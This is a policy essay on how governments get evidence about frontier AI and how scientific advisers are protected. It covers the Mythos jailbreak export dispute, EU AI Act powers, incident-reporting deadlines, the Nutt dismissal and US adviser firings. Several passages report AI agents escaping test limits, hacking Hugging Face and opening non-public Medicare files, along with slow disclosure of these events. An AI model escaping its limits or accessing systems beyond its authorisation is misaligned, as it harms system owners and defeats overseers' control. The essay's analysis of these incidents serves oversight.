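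The dispute depended on a scientific question, which was how much more an attacker could do with the jailbreak than without it. Amazon's researchers had found the technique, and Amazon had told the government. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models, and several weaker ones found the same software flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the jailbreak added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. The results come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, but an independent tester with Amazon's report and access to the models could probably have checked them within days.

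Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for judging how serious a jailbreak is: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily other people could find it. An adviser could put the same questions to the government's own testers before a minister acts. In June, nothing guaranteed that anyone would ask them. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

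Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected American organisations on 26 June, citing "appropriate safeguards" (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) treats this as another reversal in an unsettled policy. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. CAISSI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

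An adviser should ask what blocking 99% of attempts means in practice. If the rate were exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, somebody who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through at least once. However, Anthropic might notice the attempts and close the account, and it says that what gets through is too vague to help an attacker. Both points are plausible, and testers can check them.

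The government also came out of the episode with promises from Anthropic to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and provide computing power for their tests. Anthropic may have offered some of this anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But threatening a company's sales is an unreliable way for an adviser to get information. Export control experts doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority, because customers use these models remotely and nobody exports them in the usual sense. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain*, also considered the legal basis unsettled. Even where export controls can stop a company from supplying a model, they don't oblige it to answer questions.

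### The European Union's powers

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documents the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to assess its compliance. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough or if it is investigating a serious risk across the Union. The Commission can request access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", which probably covers a version of the model without safeguards. A company that refuses or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026.

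The AI Office's powers to obtain information under the EU AI Act are slower to use than they look. Before it evaluates a model, the Office must consult a board of representatives from the member states, and when it is checking compliance, it must normally try to get the information from documents first. It must also state a legal basis and a purpose, so it can't request information just to see what is there. The Act mainly concerns models on the European market. A model that a company uses only inside its California offices may well fall outside the Act, although the strongest models are likely to be there.

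The Act does not require the Commission to announce a request, so the public may learn of its first use of either article only if a company or an official mentions it. The AI Office can also hold an informal dialogue with a company before sending a formal request. Many companies will presumably provide documents at that stage, so the number of formal requests will be a poor measure of how much the powers achieve.

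Information that AI developers provide under the EU AI Act goes to the AI Office and to any independent experts the Commission appoints for an evaluation, who may come from the Act's scientific panel. Confidentiality rules bind all of them. The Commission's general scientific advisers and the chief scientific advisers of member states have no automatic right to see the information. The simplest solution would be for the Commission to appoint one of them as an expert. A British adviser has no claim to the information under the Act.

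### Duties to report incidents

Besides testing what models might do, governments can require developers to report incidents that have already happened. California has done so since January 2026. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, information that outside tests cannot supply.

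The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, so an adviser in any of these could see a report if the office chose to share it. The public has no right to see the reports but will get an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for most other serious harm. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to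 national authorities.

Britain has no comparable law for frontier AI. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, then asked about the incident in the same letter to Narayan, the AI minister, in which she raised Clifford's job. She asked what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether he thought them adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

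### Eighty-three days

The Australian Medicare breach is a good test of these deadlines, because its main dates are public. The agent opened non-public files on 19 June 2026. OpenAI had documented this by 12 August, 54 days later, and took another 29 days to tell the agency. (Some accounts date the breach to 18 June, which makes the total 84 days instead of 83. The time difference between California and Australia may explain this.)

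Suppose OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and each rule had applied to it. OpenAI may have noticed something earlier, in which case the deadlines would have been earlier too.

| Rule | Time allowed | Last day to report | Days after the breach | Would the incident qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, danger to life | 24 hours | 13 August | 55 | No |
| EU code, critical infrastructure | 2 days | 14 August | 56 | Probably not |
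| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August | 57 | Probably not |
| EU code, cybersecurity breach | 5 days | 17 August | 59 | Arguable |
| California, other incidents | 15 days | 27 August | 69 | Probably not |
| What OpenAI did | None | 10 September | 83 | |

California's law covers a developer's loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law probably doesn't cover an agent that opens files on a statistics portal. New York's law largely follows California's definitions.

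The European case is closer. The code mentions cyberattacks, and an agent breaking into a government portal looks like one. But the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, disrupted infrastructure, serious damage to property, or a breach of the Union's laws on fundamental rights. Opening files in Canberra may have had none of these results. A cautious company would report it anyway, but a company that preferred not to could make a respectable argument that it didn't have to.

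None of these rules requires a developer to notify a government when the developer's agent has entered that government's computers. Even a perfect report would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the EU, and the Australian government would have had to wait for them to pass it on.

When the deadlines start is a bigger problem than who receives the reports, because they all run from the moment the company finds out or reaches a conclusion about what happened. New York's 72-hour deadline would have brought the news forward by 26 days. Even if OpenAI had reported on 12 August itself, Australia would still have waited 54 days, about two-thirds of the actual delay. Such a rule also gives companies little reason to look harder, because they only have to report what they discover.

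A better rule would start earlier, by requiring developers to log every outside system that their agents connect to and to review the logs within, say, seven days. If the company then had three days to tell the owner of the system and that country's government, Australia would have heard by 29 June. The review would produce false alarms and miss some intrusions, and a company with many thousands of agents would have to automate most of it. This seems a reasonable condition for letting software act on other people's computers. Each government should also name one office to receive these reports, so that they don't go to a public tip-off inbox as OpenAI's email did. That office should be required to copy the reports to the scientific adviser.

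### Evaluators inside the companies

Another way to shorten the delay is to place an evaluator in the developer's offices with an account on its systems. The evaluator could learn of an incident on the same day as the staff, see unpublished tests, and watch how the company uses unreleased models. The American nuclear regulator similarly stations resident inspectors at power plants, where they have unrestricted access. It moves them to other sites after some years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

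For AI, this route still depends on the developers' consent, so the terms of an evaluator's placement matter more than the placement itself. An evaluator whom the company chooses and pays, and who reports only to its board, may make the company safer but will tell a government nothing. An adviser should seek a right for the evaluator to report serious concerns directly to a named public body without the company's approval, and protection if the evaluator uses it. The company can reasonably ask to remove trade secrets from anything published, but not from what the adviser reads. Anthropic's promise in June to lend its staff to government testers can help them get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model, but it doesn't give the government an evaluator inside the company.

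### Depending on the companies for facts

Each of these routes leaves the developer with much control over what the government learns. Scholars of regulation call the extreme case information capture, in which companies gain influence over decisions through the volume and technical difficulty of the information they supply. This can happen without anyone lying, because officials who get most of their facts from the companies come to see the problem as the companies do.

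Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for information capture in the written comments that anyone may send to US federal agencies. They analysed 2,664 of the comments sent in response to 40 official requests related to AI, from 10 agencies. They used an AI model to extract the sources that each comment cited, then sorted these into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. Among comments of equal length, those from businesses cited less evidence than the others, while those from universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

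This is reassuring, but only about public comments. A developer that describes its own unpublished tests may have nothing to cite, so it can cite little and still have a large advantage in knowledge. The number of citations also does not measure influence. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules.

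The results also describe organisations better than citizens, because the researchers removed 10,452 of the 13,698 comments as too short, and most of those came from individuals. They kept only requests that had led to a government response. About four in five of the citations their software extracted were correct when checked against comments they had marked by hand. These limits don't undermine the broad comparison between groups, but the study can't show what companies tell officials in meetings or during a confidential test. Those channels are probably more important for frontier AI, as the private calls and daily meetings of June 2026 suggest.

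When testing is voluntary, an institute that embarrasses a developer may not get the next model, and its staff know this. There is no public evidence that AISI has softened a finding to keep its access, and its exclusion in September seems to have had more to do with the US government than with anything AISI had published. But an adviser who hears only from AISI can't rule out that it has softened findings.

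Some of the best information comes from people who do not depend on the developer's permission. The owners of systems that agents break into have their own logs. Cloud companies and large customers test the models they buy, and Amazon found the flaw in Fable 5. Former employees know which tests a company ran and dropped. These sources have their own interests. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and competes with other AI suppliers, and former employees may be angry with the company they left. An adviser should still ask at least one of these sources about any claim that a decision depends on, and tell the minister which facts came only from the developer.

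## Publishing advice and disagreeing with ministers in public

Even when an adviser has all the evidence and reaches a sound conclusion, the minister may reject it or describe it wrongly in Parliament. The adviser must then choose between keeping quiet and disagreeing in public. Britain's present rules on this grew out of a 2009 case in which the home secretary dismissed the chairman of the government's drugs council over a published lecture.

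### David Nutt and the drugs council

The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 puts illegal drugs into three classes, which determine the maximum penalties. The maximum for possession is seven years in prison for a class A drug, five for class B and two for class C. The act also set up the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, whose members include scientists, doctors and police officers. Ministers must consult it before they move a drug to another class, but they don't have to follow its advice.

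David Nutt, a psychiatrist who studies how drugs affect the brain, chaired the council in 2009. He had argued for years that the classes did not match the harm that drugs do. In a 2007 paper in *The Lancet*, he and three colleagues scored 20 substances on nine kinds of harm, three of them physical, three related to dependence and three social, such as health care costs. Alcohol and tobacco scored as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, although LSD and ecstasy were in class A. Nutt later called the nine categories arbitrary but sensible, and he and his colleagues had not agreed how much weight to give each one. A different weighting could have changed the order, but the method was public and anyone could challenge it.

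The government moved cannabis from class B to class C in January 2004. Three years later, worried about stronger varieties, it asked the council to review that decision. The council's 2008 report found a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, and recommended leaving the drug in class C. *Reefer madness* (Krebs, 2009) describes this as a majority view. Jacqui Smith, then home secretary, accepted everything in the report except the advice on classification, and cannabis went back to class B in January 2009. She told Parliament that she had considered public perception and policing as well as the science, and that it was right to be cautious when the harm was in doubt. The council then recommended moving ecstasy from class A to class B, and the government rejected that advice too.

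Nutt also wrote a tongue-in-cheek journal article in January 2009 that compared the risks of ecstasy with those of horse-riding. Smith telephoned him to complain and told MPs that his comments "went beyond the scientific advice that I expect from him", Times Higher Education reported. John Beddington, the GCSA, wrote to her with concerns about her criticism. In a response to a parliamentary committee, published days before it dismissed Nutt, the government cited Beddington's letter as proof that it valued independent advisers. The Labour MP Lynne Jones pointed out the contradiction to the new home secretary, Alan Johnson (Jones (2009), *Scientific Advice and Government*).

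### The lecture and the dismissal

In July 2009 Nutt lectured at King's College London at the invitation of the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a research charity. Much of the lecture, published as Nutt (2009), *Estimating drug harms*, explained the council's report on cannabis. He said that people who smoke cannabis are about 2.6 times as likely as others to have a psychotic-like experience, whereas tobacco smokers are 20 times as likely to get lung cancer. To prevent one episode of schizophrenia, he said, the government would have to stop about 5,000 men in their early twenties from ever using cannabis. He answered Smith's appeal to public perception with the council's poll of 1,003 people, in which 58% wanted cannabis in class A or B, but 68% wanted the penalty for possession to be two years at most or nothing.

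Nutt also argued that Smith's cautious approach devalued evidence, and that using the classes to send political messages "undermines the Act". The centre published the lecture on 29 October, and the next day Johnson asked Nutt to resign.

Johnson wrote that he had lost confidence in Nutt's advice and could not have public confusion between scientific advice and policy (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). Three days later he told the Commons that Nutt's role was "to advise rather than criticise Government policy" (The Independent, *I lost confidence in drugs adviser, says Johnson*). In a letter to the Guardian, he added that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy. He also complained that Nutt had not made clear he was speaking personally, and that he had published material without first showing it to the Home Office.

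Some of these reasons were better than others. Johnson soon conceded that the Home Office and the council's secretariat had known about both the article and the lecture in advance, according to a Guardian report relayed in Lib Dem Voice's *Alan Johnson rejects Evan Harris’ claim that he misled MPs over Nutt*. Richard Garside, whose centre had invited Nutt, insisted that Nutt had never mentioned being the council's chairman or given the impression of speaking for it. The published text does identify Nutt only by his university. But he says "we" when he means the council, and much of the lecture is about its work, so a listener could easily have thought he was speaking for it.

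Johnson's best argument was that Nutt was campaigning, because Nutt had gone beyond the evidence to criticise how ministers used the law. Civitas' *Was Alan Johnson Right to Call for Professor Nutt’s Resignation?* (2009) defended the dismissal because of what Nutt had agreed to when he became chair. Prime Minister Gordon Brown and the Conservative opposition also supported it. Yet most of the lecture repeated advice the council had already published. Nutt was an unpaid outsider with an academic career, and governments appoint such people partly because they are used to speaking freely. If Johnson was worried that the public might be confused about whose view it was hearing, he could have asked for a clear disclaimer.

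Nutt replied that the government had overstepped the line by making decisions on scientific questions before consulting its experts (*U.K. Drug Czar Fired for Saying Illegal Drugs Less Harmful Than Alcohol*). Beddington told BBC News that he agreed with the scientific evidence, which he called "absolutely clear cut". But he thought that trust between Nutt and Johnson had broken down, which made it difficult for Nutt to stay (*Minister 'appalled' by Nutt exit*).

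### What happened to the council and the law

Two members, the chemist Les King and the pharmacist Marion Walker, resigned at once. King, who had written the *Lancet* paper with Nutt, accused Johnson of denying Nutt his right to free speech, The Times reported in *Scientists Quit Government Drugs Body Over David Nutt Sacking*. The remaining members wrote to Johnson that a majority of them had "serious concerns" about the dismissal and the council's future, according to The Independent.

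Ministers had sometimes rejected the council's advice within minutes of publication. When Johnson met the council on 10 November, he agreed that a home secretary inclined to reject its advice would first meet the chairman, then send the whole council written reasons before commenting in public. Three more members still resigned after the meeting, and Nutt compared the concessions to rearranging deckchairs on the Titanic. Polly Taylor, who left later, wrote that she did not trust the government's use of the council's advice.

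The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies counted five resignations by March 2010. *Report of the 2010 NDPB Review of the Advisory Council* (Omand, 2010) gives seven for the autumn of 2009, and it isn't clear why the totals differ. David Omand, a former head of the Home Office, did the review for the coalition government that took office in May 2010. The coalition kept the council, which already had an interim chairman, the pharmacologist Les Iversen. Omand thought Johnson's promise to give written reasons was "very sensible" and wanted it in the council's working rules.

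The row changed how ministers were supposed to reject advice, but drug policy did not move towards Nutt's position. When Omand reported in December 2010, cannabis was still in class B and ecstasy in class A, and the new ministers were putting more emphasis on abstinence. By then Nutt had set up an independent drugs committee outside government.

### The Principles of 2010

Within weeks of the dismissal, senior scientists including Martin Rees, the president of the Royal Society, drew up principles for the treatment of independent advisers. The government issued its own draft in December and published the final version, *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010), on 24 March. Four of its clauses apply directly to a case like Nutt's.

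Under the first, advisers "should be free from political interference with their work". This protects how they reach their conclusions, so a minister may not tell a committee what to find. A related clause forbids the government to prejudge advice, or to criticise or reject it before publication. That clause addresses Nutt's complaint that ministers made up their minds too early. But freedom from interference would not have prevented his dismissal, because Johnson had not tried to change the council's findings.

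The second clause leaves advisers free to publish and present their research without showing it to the department first. It clearly covers the *Lancet* paper, and probably the horse-riding article, since that appeared in a scientific journal, although it was an editorial and not a report of new research.

The third lets advisers communicate their advice publicly, within normal confidentiality limits, "including when it appears to be inconsistent with government policy". They may also deal with the media independently, but should make clear in what capacity they are speaking. The clause would have protected what Nutt told his audience about the council's advice on cannabis and ecstasy. It is less clear whether it would have protected his criticism of Smith's reasoning, which was neither research nor advice the council had given.

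The dispute was over the fourth clause, which stated that "government and its scientific advisers should not act to undermine mutual trust". After protests, ministers dropped the draft's request that the two sides "work together to reach a shared position". They kept the clause on trust, which more than 40 eminent scientists had asked them to remove as subjective. Lord Drayson, the science minister, told MPs that the departmental scientific advisers and the GCSA considered the clause important, and that anyone who dismissed an adviser over it would have to identify a clear breach (Corbyn (2010), *Don’t undermine mutual trust, scientific advisers told*).

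The scientists were right to object. Trust can break down when an adviser leaks a secret, but also when a minister resents an adviser for using the freedom to speak. Beddington had described Nutt's case as a breakdown of trust, so a home secretary who wanted to dismiss a similar adviser today could cite the fourth clause against someone who had relied on the third. In a statement to the Science Media Centre, Nutt said that trust has to work both ways and accused the government of breaching it over cannabis and ecstasy. He also believed that the comments for which Johnson had dismissed him would now be acceptable, and asked the government to confirm this. He was probably right about most of the lecture, but the rest could still be disputed under the clause on trust.

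The Principles also require the government to explain its decisions publicly, particularly when they conflict with scientific advice, and to represent the evidence accurately. The duty to explain is useful, though Smith had already given Parliament her reasons in 2008 without affecting the outcome. Gossop and Hall (2009), in *Clashes between the government and its expert advisers*, noted that British ministers have no obligation to accept expert advice, and the Principles did not change this.

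The Principles also contain no procedure for dismissing an adviser. The Campaign for Science and Engineering's *Principles on the treatment of independent scientific advice provided to government* (2009) had asked for a statement of how and why ministers could remove an adviser, and for a duty to consult the GCSA first. A Commons committee had more success. In UK Parliament's *Report on independent scientific advice to government* (2009), it asked for the Principles to become part of the Ministerial Code, the rules of conduct for ministers. Drayson had no power to make this change, but the coalition government put a reference to the Principles in its new code.

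### Employed advisers

The Principles protect members of scientific advisory committees and other independent advisers, but exclude "employed advisers, departmental Chief Scientific Advisers or other civil servants" because other codes of conduct apply to them. The main one is the Civil Service Code, which bars officials from disclosing official information without permission.

An outside adviser who believes a minister has breached the Principles is supposed to complain first to the department's chief scientific adviser, whom the Principles do not protect.

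Suppose a health minister tells Parliament that scientists support an AI system for sorting emergency calls, when a committee and the department's own adviser have both warned that it misses too many strokes. The committee's chair can publish the warning and give interviews about it. The departmental adviser can tell the permanent secretary and the GCSA that the minister has misled Parliament, and may well get the statement corrected, but has no right to correct it in public if nobody acts. An AI adviser in the civil service would be in the same position, and if no outside committee covered the subject, the public might never hear of the warning.

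AISI published its letter of November 2026 because Burnham asked it to. It is unclear whether the directors could have published it without his request. Secondments make the right to publish even less clear. A professor who advises the government four days a week is free to publish her research on the fifth, but the research and the advice may concern the same AI model.

The letter of appointment should set the terms for publishing advice and disagreeing with ministers in public. It could guarantee the adviser freedom to publish research after giving notice, publication of formal advice by a fixed date, and a right to correct a minister who misreports that advice. In exchange, the adviser would not campaign against the government's policy while in office. Under such terms, Nutt could have said nearly everything in his lecture about relative harms, including that ministers had rejected the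 council's advice. He would have had to leave out his attack on the political use of drug classes, or resign first. That is a real restriction. A full-time adviser who works on unpublished policy can reasonably accept it, but an unpaid committee member shouldn't have to.

### Four models of disclosure

Governments handle scientific advice in roughly four ways.

| Model | Example | What outsiders can check |
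|---|---|---|
| Confidential advice | Anne Glover's formal advice to the president of the European Commission | Nothing, unless somebody leaks it |
| Publication after the decision | British emergency science papers before 2020, which normally came out when the emergency was over | Whether the minister followed the advice, but too late to affect the decision |
| Publication by default, with stated exceptions | British scientific advisory committees | The advice and its reasoning, often before the minister decides |
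| Publication with a public government reply | What the 2010 Principles ask for when ministers depart from advice | Also why the minister disagreed |

The UK Government's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021, updated March 2024) contains the most detailed British rules for publication by default. Committees should publish at least their programmes of work, agendas, minutes, annual reports and final advice. They should normally publish advice when they give it to the department or as soon as practicable afterwards. A committee may withhold final advice if its chair and members think publication inappropriate, but it must record why. Sensitive material can go into a non-disclosed annex. A committee that delays publication should agree "realistic deadlines" for it.

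Other provisions of the code guard against misuse of the advice. The department should not make announcements on subjects related to a committee's advice unless the chair and members have cleared them. Committees should report serious disagreements among their members, and record the majority and minority positions if members can't agree. If a dispute with ministers persists, the chair should be able to explain the science publicly. However, the code is only guidance, and a committee and its department can agree not to follow parts of it, for example for security reasons.

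Nutt would have had trouble with the provision that lets members speak to the media in a personal capacity only if they do not comment on the committee's "outputs". His defenders said he had spoken personally, but his subject was largely the council's reports. The provision covers media appearances, not lectures, but a chair in his position today would still do better to speak openly as chair when explaining the committee's advice, which the code allows, and to give personal opinions on another occasion.

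SAGE, the emergency science group, is not formally an advisory committee, and several parts of the code do not apply to it directly. In the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the government did not publish SAGE's minutes or a list of its participants. It named most of the participants in early May 2020 and began releasing the minutes at the end of that month. The first lockdown had begun more than two months earlier, so the early minutes could only help people judge past decisions. Later minutes were released soon enough to inform public debate about upcoming decisions.

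### The arguments for and against secrecy

The best general argument for confidentiality is that it lets people speak frankly. Scientists change their minds during a discussion, and a minister may need to ask a basic question without reading about it in the newspaper. Publishing every exchange could discourage people from writing things down, as the fear of leaks does. Publicity can also expose scientists to abuse, as it did for some during the pandemic.

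However, most of this concerns the discussion rather than the conclusion. Under the code, minutes generally do not attribute remarks to individuals, so a member can argue against the majority without the press portraying them as a rebel. A government can publish the final advice while keeping the adviser's conversations and early drafts private.

Security is a better reason to withhold the advice itself. If an adviser reports that an AI model can help attack a particular water-treatment system, the details could be useful to an attacker. Commercial secrecy can also be a reason, because AI developers may share less with a government that publishes everything. The code treats non-disclosure agreements as a last resort but allows them for commercially sensitive information and information that could affect public safety. Committees should publish how many they have issued.

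The main danger of secrecy is that only the minister can tell the public what the adviser said. A ministry can withhold facts, as in the BSE case, but a minister can also mislead people about advice by misremembering it. During the Commons debate on Nutt's dismissal, an MP asked Johnson whether it would have been irresponsible for Smith to take Nutt's advice and lower the classification of cannabis if more young people had then used it. Johnson agreed and said this was why Smith had rejected the advice. But the council had advised her to leave cannabis in its existing class, which anyone could check because its report was public.

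Jones also challenged Johnson with the government's own figures. The share of people aged 16 to 24 who reported using cannabis in the previous year had fallen from 25.3% in 2003/04 to 18% in 2007/08, while the drug was in class C. This doesn't prove that the lower class reduced use, and Nutt himself said that nobody knew whether the two were connected. But Jones could challenge the minister's account because the evidence was available, and if the advice had been confidential, Johnson's version would probably have gone uncorrected.

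Secrecy can hurt the adviser as well. Because Glover's formal advice was confidential, she could not answer her critics by producing it.

### A split rule for AI

For AI advice, the obvious compromise is to divide each formal report into a public summary and a classified annex. The summary would give the conclusion, how confident the adviser is, any serious dissent, and which version of the model the evidence is about. The annex would contain attack methods, trade secrets and intelligence. The government would have to publish the summary within a fixed time, say 30 days after the minister received the report, and reply within another 30. The code of practice already allows a closed annex but doesn't specify how many days the government has to publish advice.

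The rule works best where little is secret. If an adviser finds that an AI system makes too many mistakes in assessing benefit claims, the summary can include nearly everything. The minister may still use the system because it is cheaper, but must give that reason. Smith's reply on cannabis was useful in this way because it showed that part of her disagreement with the council was about policing and public opinion rather than pharmacology.

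The American export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 are a harder case. An adviser could have reported whether Amazon's jailbreak made attacks much easier, and left the technique to the annex. But the controls lasted only 18 days, so a summary due after 30 days would have come out after the dispute ended. So if ministers act on the advice or cite it in public, the summary should be published at the same time, or within a few days in an emergency. Omand thought ministers who accept the drugs council's advice were entitled to rely on it publicly as the scientific basis for their policy, and it is fair to ask that people can read the advice when ministers do this.

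Sometimes even a short summary would give too much away. If testers discover that a model can break into the software that most hospitals use, an attacker would learn something from that fact alone. According to the code of practice's guidance on individual cases, the "fact of" something can be as sensitive as the detail. In that situation, the government should be able to postpone the summary until the hospitals have fixed the flaw. It could still announce that it was withholding one piece of advice and give a date for reconsidering. A senior official outside the department concerned should have to approve each postponement, so that a minister can't keep delaying publication to avoid embarrassment.

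Developers give AISI access to unreleased models voluntarily and might stop if the results appeared in a public summary. The access agreement should therefore set the rule for publication before testing starts. The company might get ten days to check the summary for trade secrets, without any right to change the conclusion. If a company refuses these terms, the adviser could publish that fact, much as the code of practice lets committees report who refused them information and on what grounds.

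Most readers of a split report cannot compare its two parts, and this is its greatest weakness. A department might move an inconvenient result into the annex and call it sensitive, leaving a summary that is accurate but misleading. The adviser, not the department, should write the summary and state in it whether anything in the annex would change a reader's conclusion. A few MPs with security clearance could then read both parts and check that the two parts agree. Few MPs are experts on AI, so they would sometimes miss things, but a department that hid something would run a greater risk of being caught.

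British advisory committees may not publish advice during an election period, and an AI adviser would presumably have to follow the same rule. The countdown to publication should pause during the campaign and resume the day after the vote, whoever has won. At other times, a fixed date helps because journalists and MPs can ask why a summary is a week late. Outsiders had no missed deadline to point to when CAISSI halted its public reports.

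## Protecting advisers from dismissal

Permission to publish unwelcome advice gives advisers little protection if the minister can dismiss them for using it. No rule required Alan Johnson to wait or to prove misconduct before dismissing David Nutt. Governments can make dismissal slower, more public or legally harder. Events in the United States and Brazil have tested several of these protections.

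### From no protection to an outside body

| Protection | What the minister must do | What it would stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Any dismissal |
| Fixed term | Appoint the adviser for a set number of years | Routine replacement when a new minister arrives | Early dismissal, unless the law forbids it |
| Published reasons | Explain the dismissal in writing | Dismissals too embarrassing to explain | Vague reasons, such as a loss of trust |
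| Notice to the legislature | Tell parliament some weeks beforehand | Sudden dismissal in the middle of a dispute | A minister who is willing to wait |
| For-cause protection | Show a reason that the law lists, such as misconduct or incapacity | Dismissal over an unwelcome finding | A pretext that a court accepts, or a refusal to renew the term |
| Appointment or removal by an outside body | Persuade a parliament or an independent commission | Dismissal by the minister alone | A majority that does what the minister wants |

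A fixed term protects an adviser less than it seems to, because it usually limits how long they can serve without guaranteeing that they stay that long. In 1789 James Madison proposed that the comptroller of the US Treasury serve for a number of years "unless sooner removed by the President", a phrase Chief Justice John Roberts quotes in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

A legal duty to notify the legislature did not protect American inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, from dismissal in 2025. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with detailed reasons, before removing one. In January 2025 Donald Trump dismissed about 17 of them without notice. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but she did not reinstate them, partly because he could then have given notice and dismissed them again after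 30 days.

For-cause protection goes further because a court can examine whether the stated cause is real. For it to work, the law must list the causes precisely. A law that allowed dismissal for "loss of confidence" would not have stopped Johnson, who gave that reason. Officials are most secure when the executive cannot remove them at all. Britain's Comptroller and Auditor General, who audits government spending, serves a single ten-year term, and the monarch can remove the holder only if both Houses of Parliament ask.

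### The US vaccine committee, June 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices is a panel of outside experts that advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, on who should get which vaccines. Its advice has unusual authority because private insurers and Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, must cover the vaccines it recommends, as the government explained in its *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026).

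On 9 June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* in The Defender, which is published by a campaign group that Kennedy used to chair. He argued more broadly that public distrust and perceived conflicts of interest had undermined confidence in vaccine policy, RISE Health reported in *Federal judge stops HHS, CDC vaccine policy overhaul*. His department added that, without the dismissals, the Trump administration could not have appointed a majority of the committee until 2028. The former members wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* that month that the dismissals, the hurried new appointments and cuts to CDC staff had badly weakened the vaccination programme.

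Kennedy made his first new appointments two days after the dismissals and added more members in September and January. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for Covid-19 vaccines and for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 over earlier vaccine changes and later extended the case to the committee's membership.

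On 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments and all the new committee's votes. He found that Kennedy had probably broken the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires such panels to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people, according to Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026). The order is preliminary, as Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) notes, and it did not reinstate the 17 dismissed members.

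The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. At a hearing on 6 October, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointments. The committee has not met since the March order. Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a commentary sympathetic to Kennedy's aims, reports that by mid-November officials had cancelled three meetings and set the next for February 2027. The CDC is asking for nominations, but the government's lawyer told the appeals court that any new members might face the same challenge.

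American law gave the 17 members almost no protection from dismissal, even though their terms were staggered. Malone and Malone argue in *ACIP Goes Back to Court* that mass replacement was not new. In 2021 the Biden administration removed the members of two scientific panels at the Environmental Protection Agency, and a court rejected dismissed advisers' claims that the new panels were unbalanced. Robert Malone was one of Kennedy's appointees, so he has an interest in the argument, but the precedent does show that a minister can usually replace an entire advisory committee lawfully.

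The members' terms did not stop Kennedy from dismissing them all, but the rule requiring a balanced committee limited whom he could appoint in their place, so he gained less from the dismissals. Such a rule is awkward to enforce because a judge has to assess scientific qualifications. Retsef Levi, another of Kennedy's appointees, told The Defender that he could not see how Judge Murphy was qualified to do that. Enforcing the rule has also left the committee empty so far. Moderna's new flu vaccine was approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over, but it has no recommendation, so most private insurers need not pay for it, as Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* explains.

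### Susan Monarez, August 2025

The committee's recommendations normally take effect only when the CDC's director adopts them. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, became director on 31 July 2025 and was the first to need the Senate's consent. On 27 August the health department announced that she had left. Her lawyers replied that she had not resigned and that only the president could dismiss her. The White House then said that the president had dismissed her because she was not aligned with his agenda.

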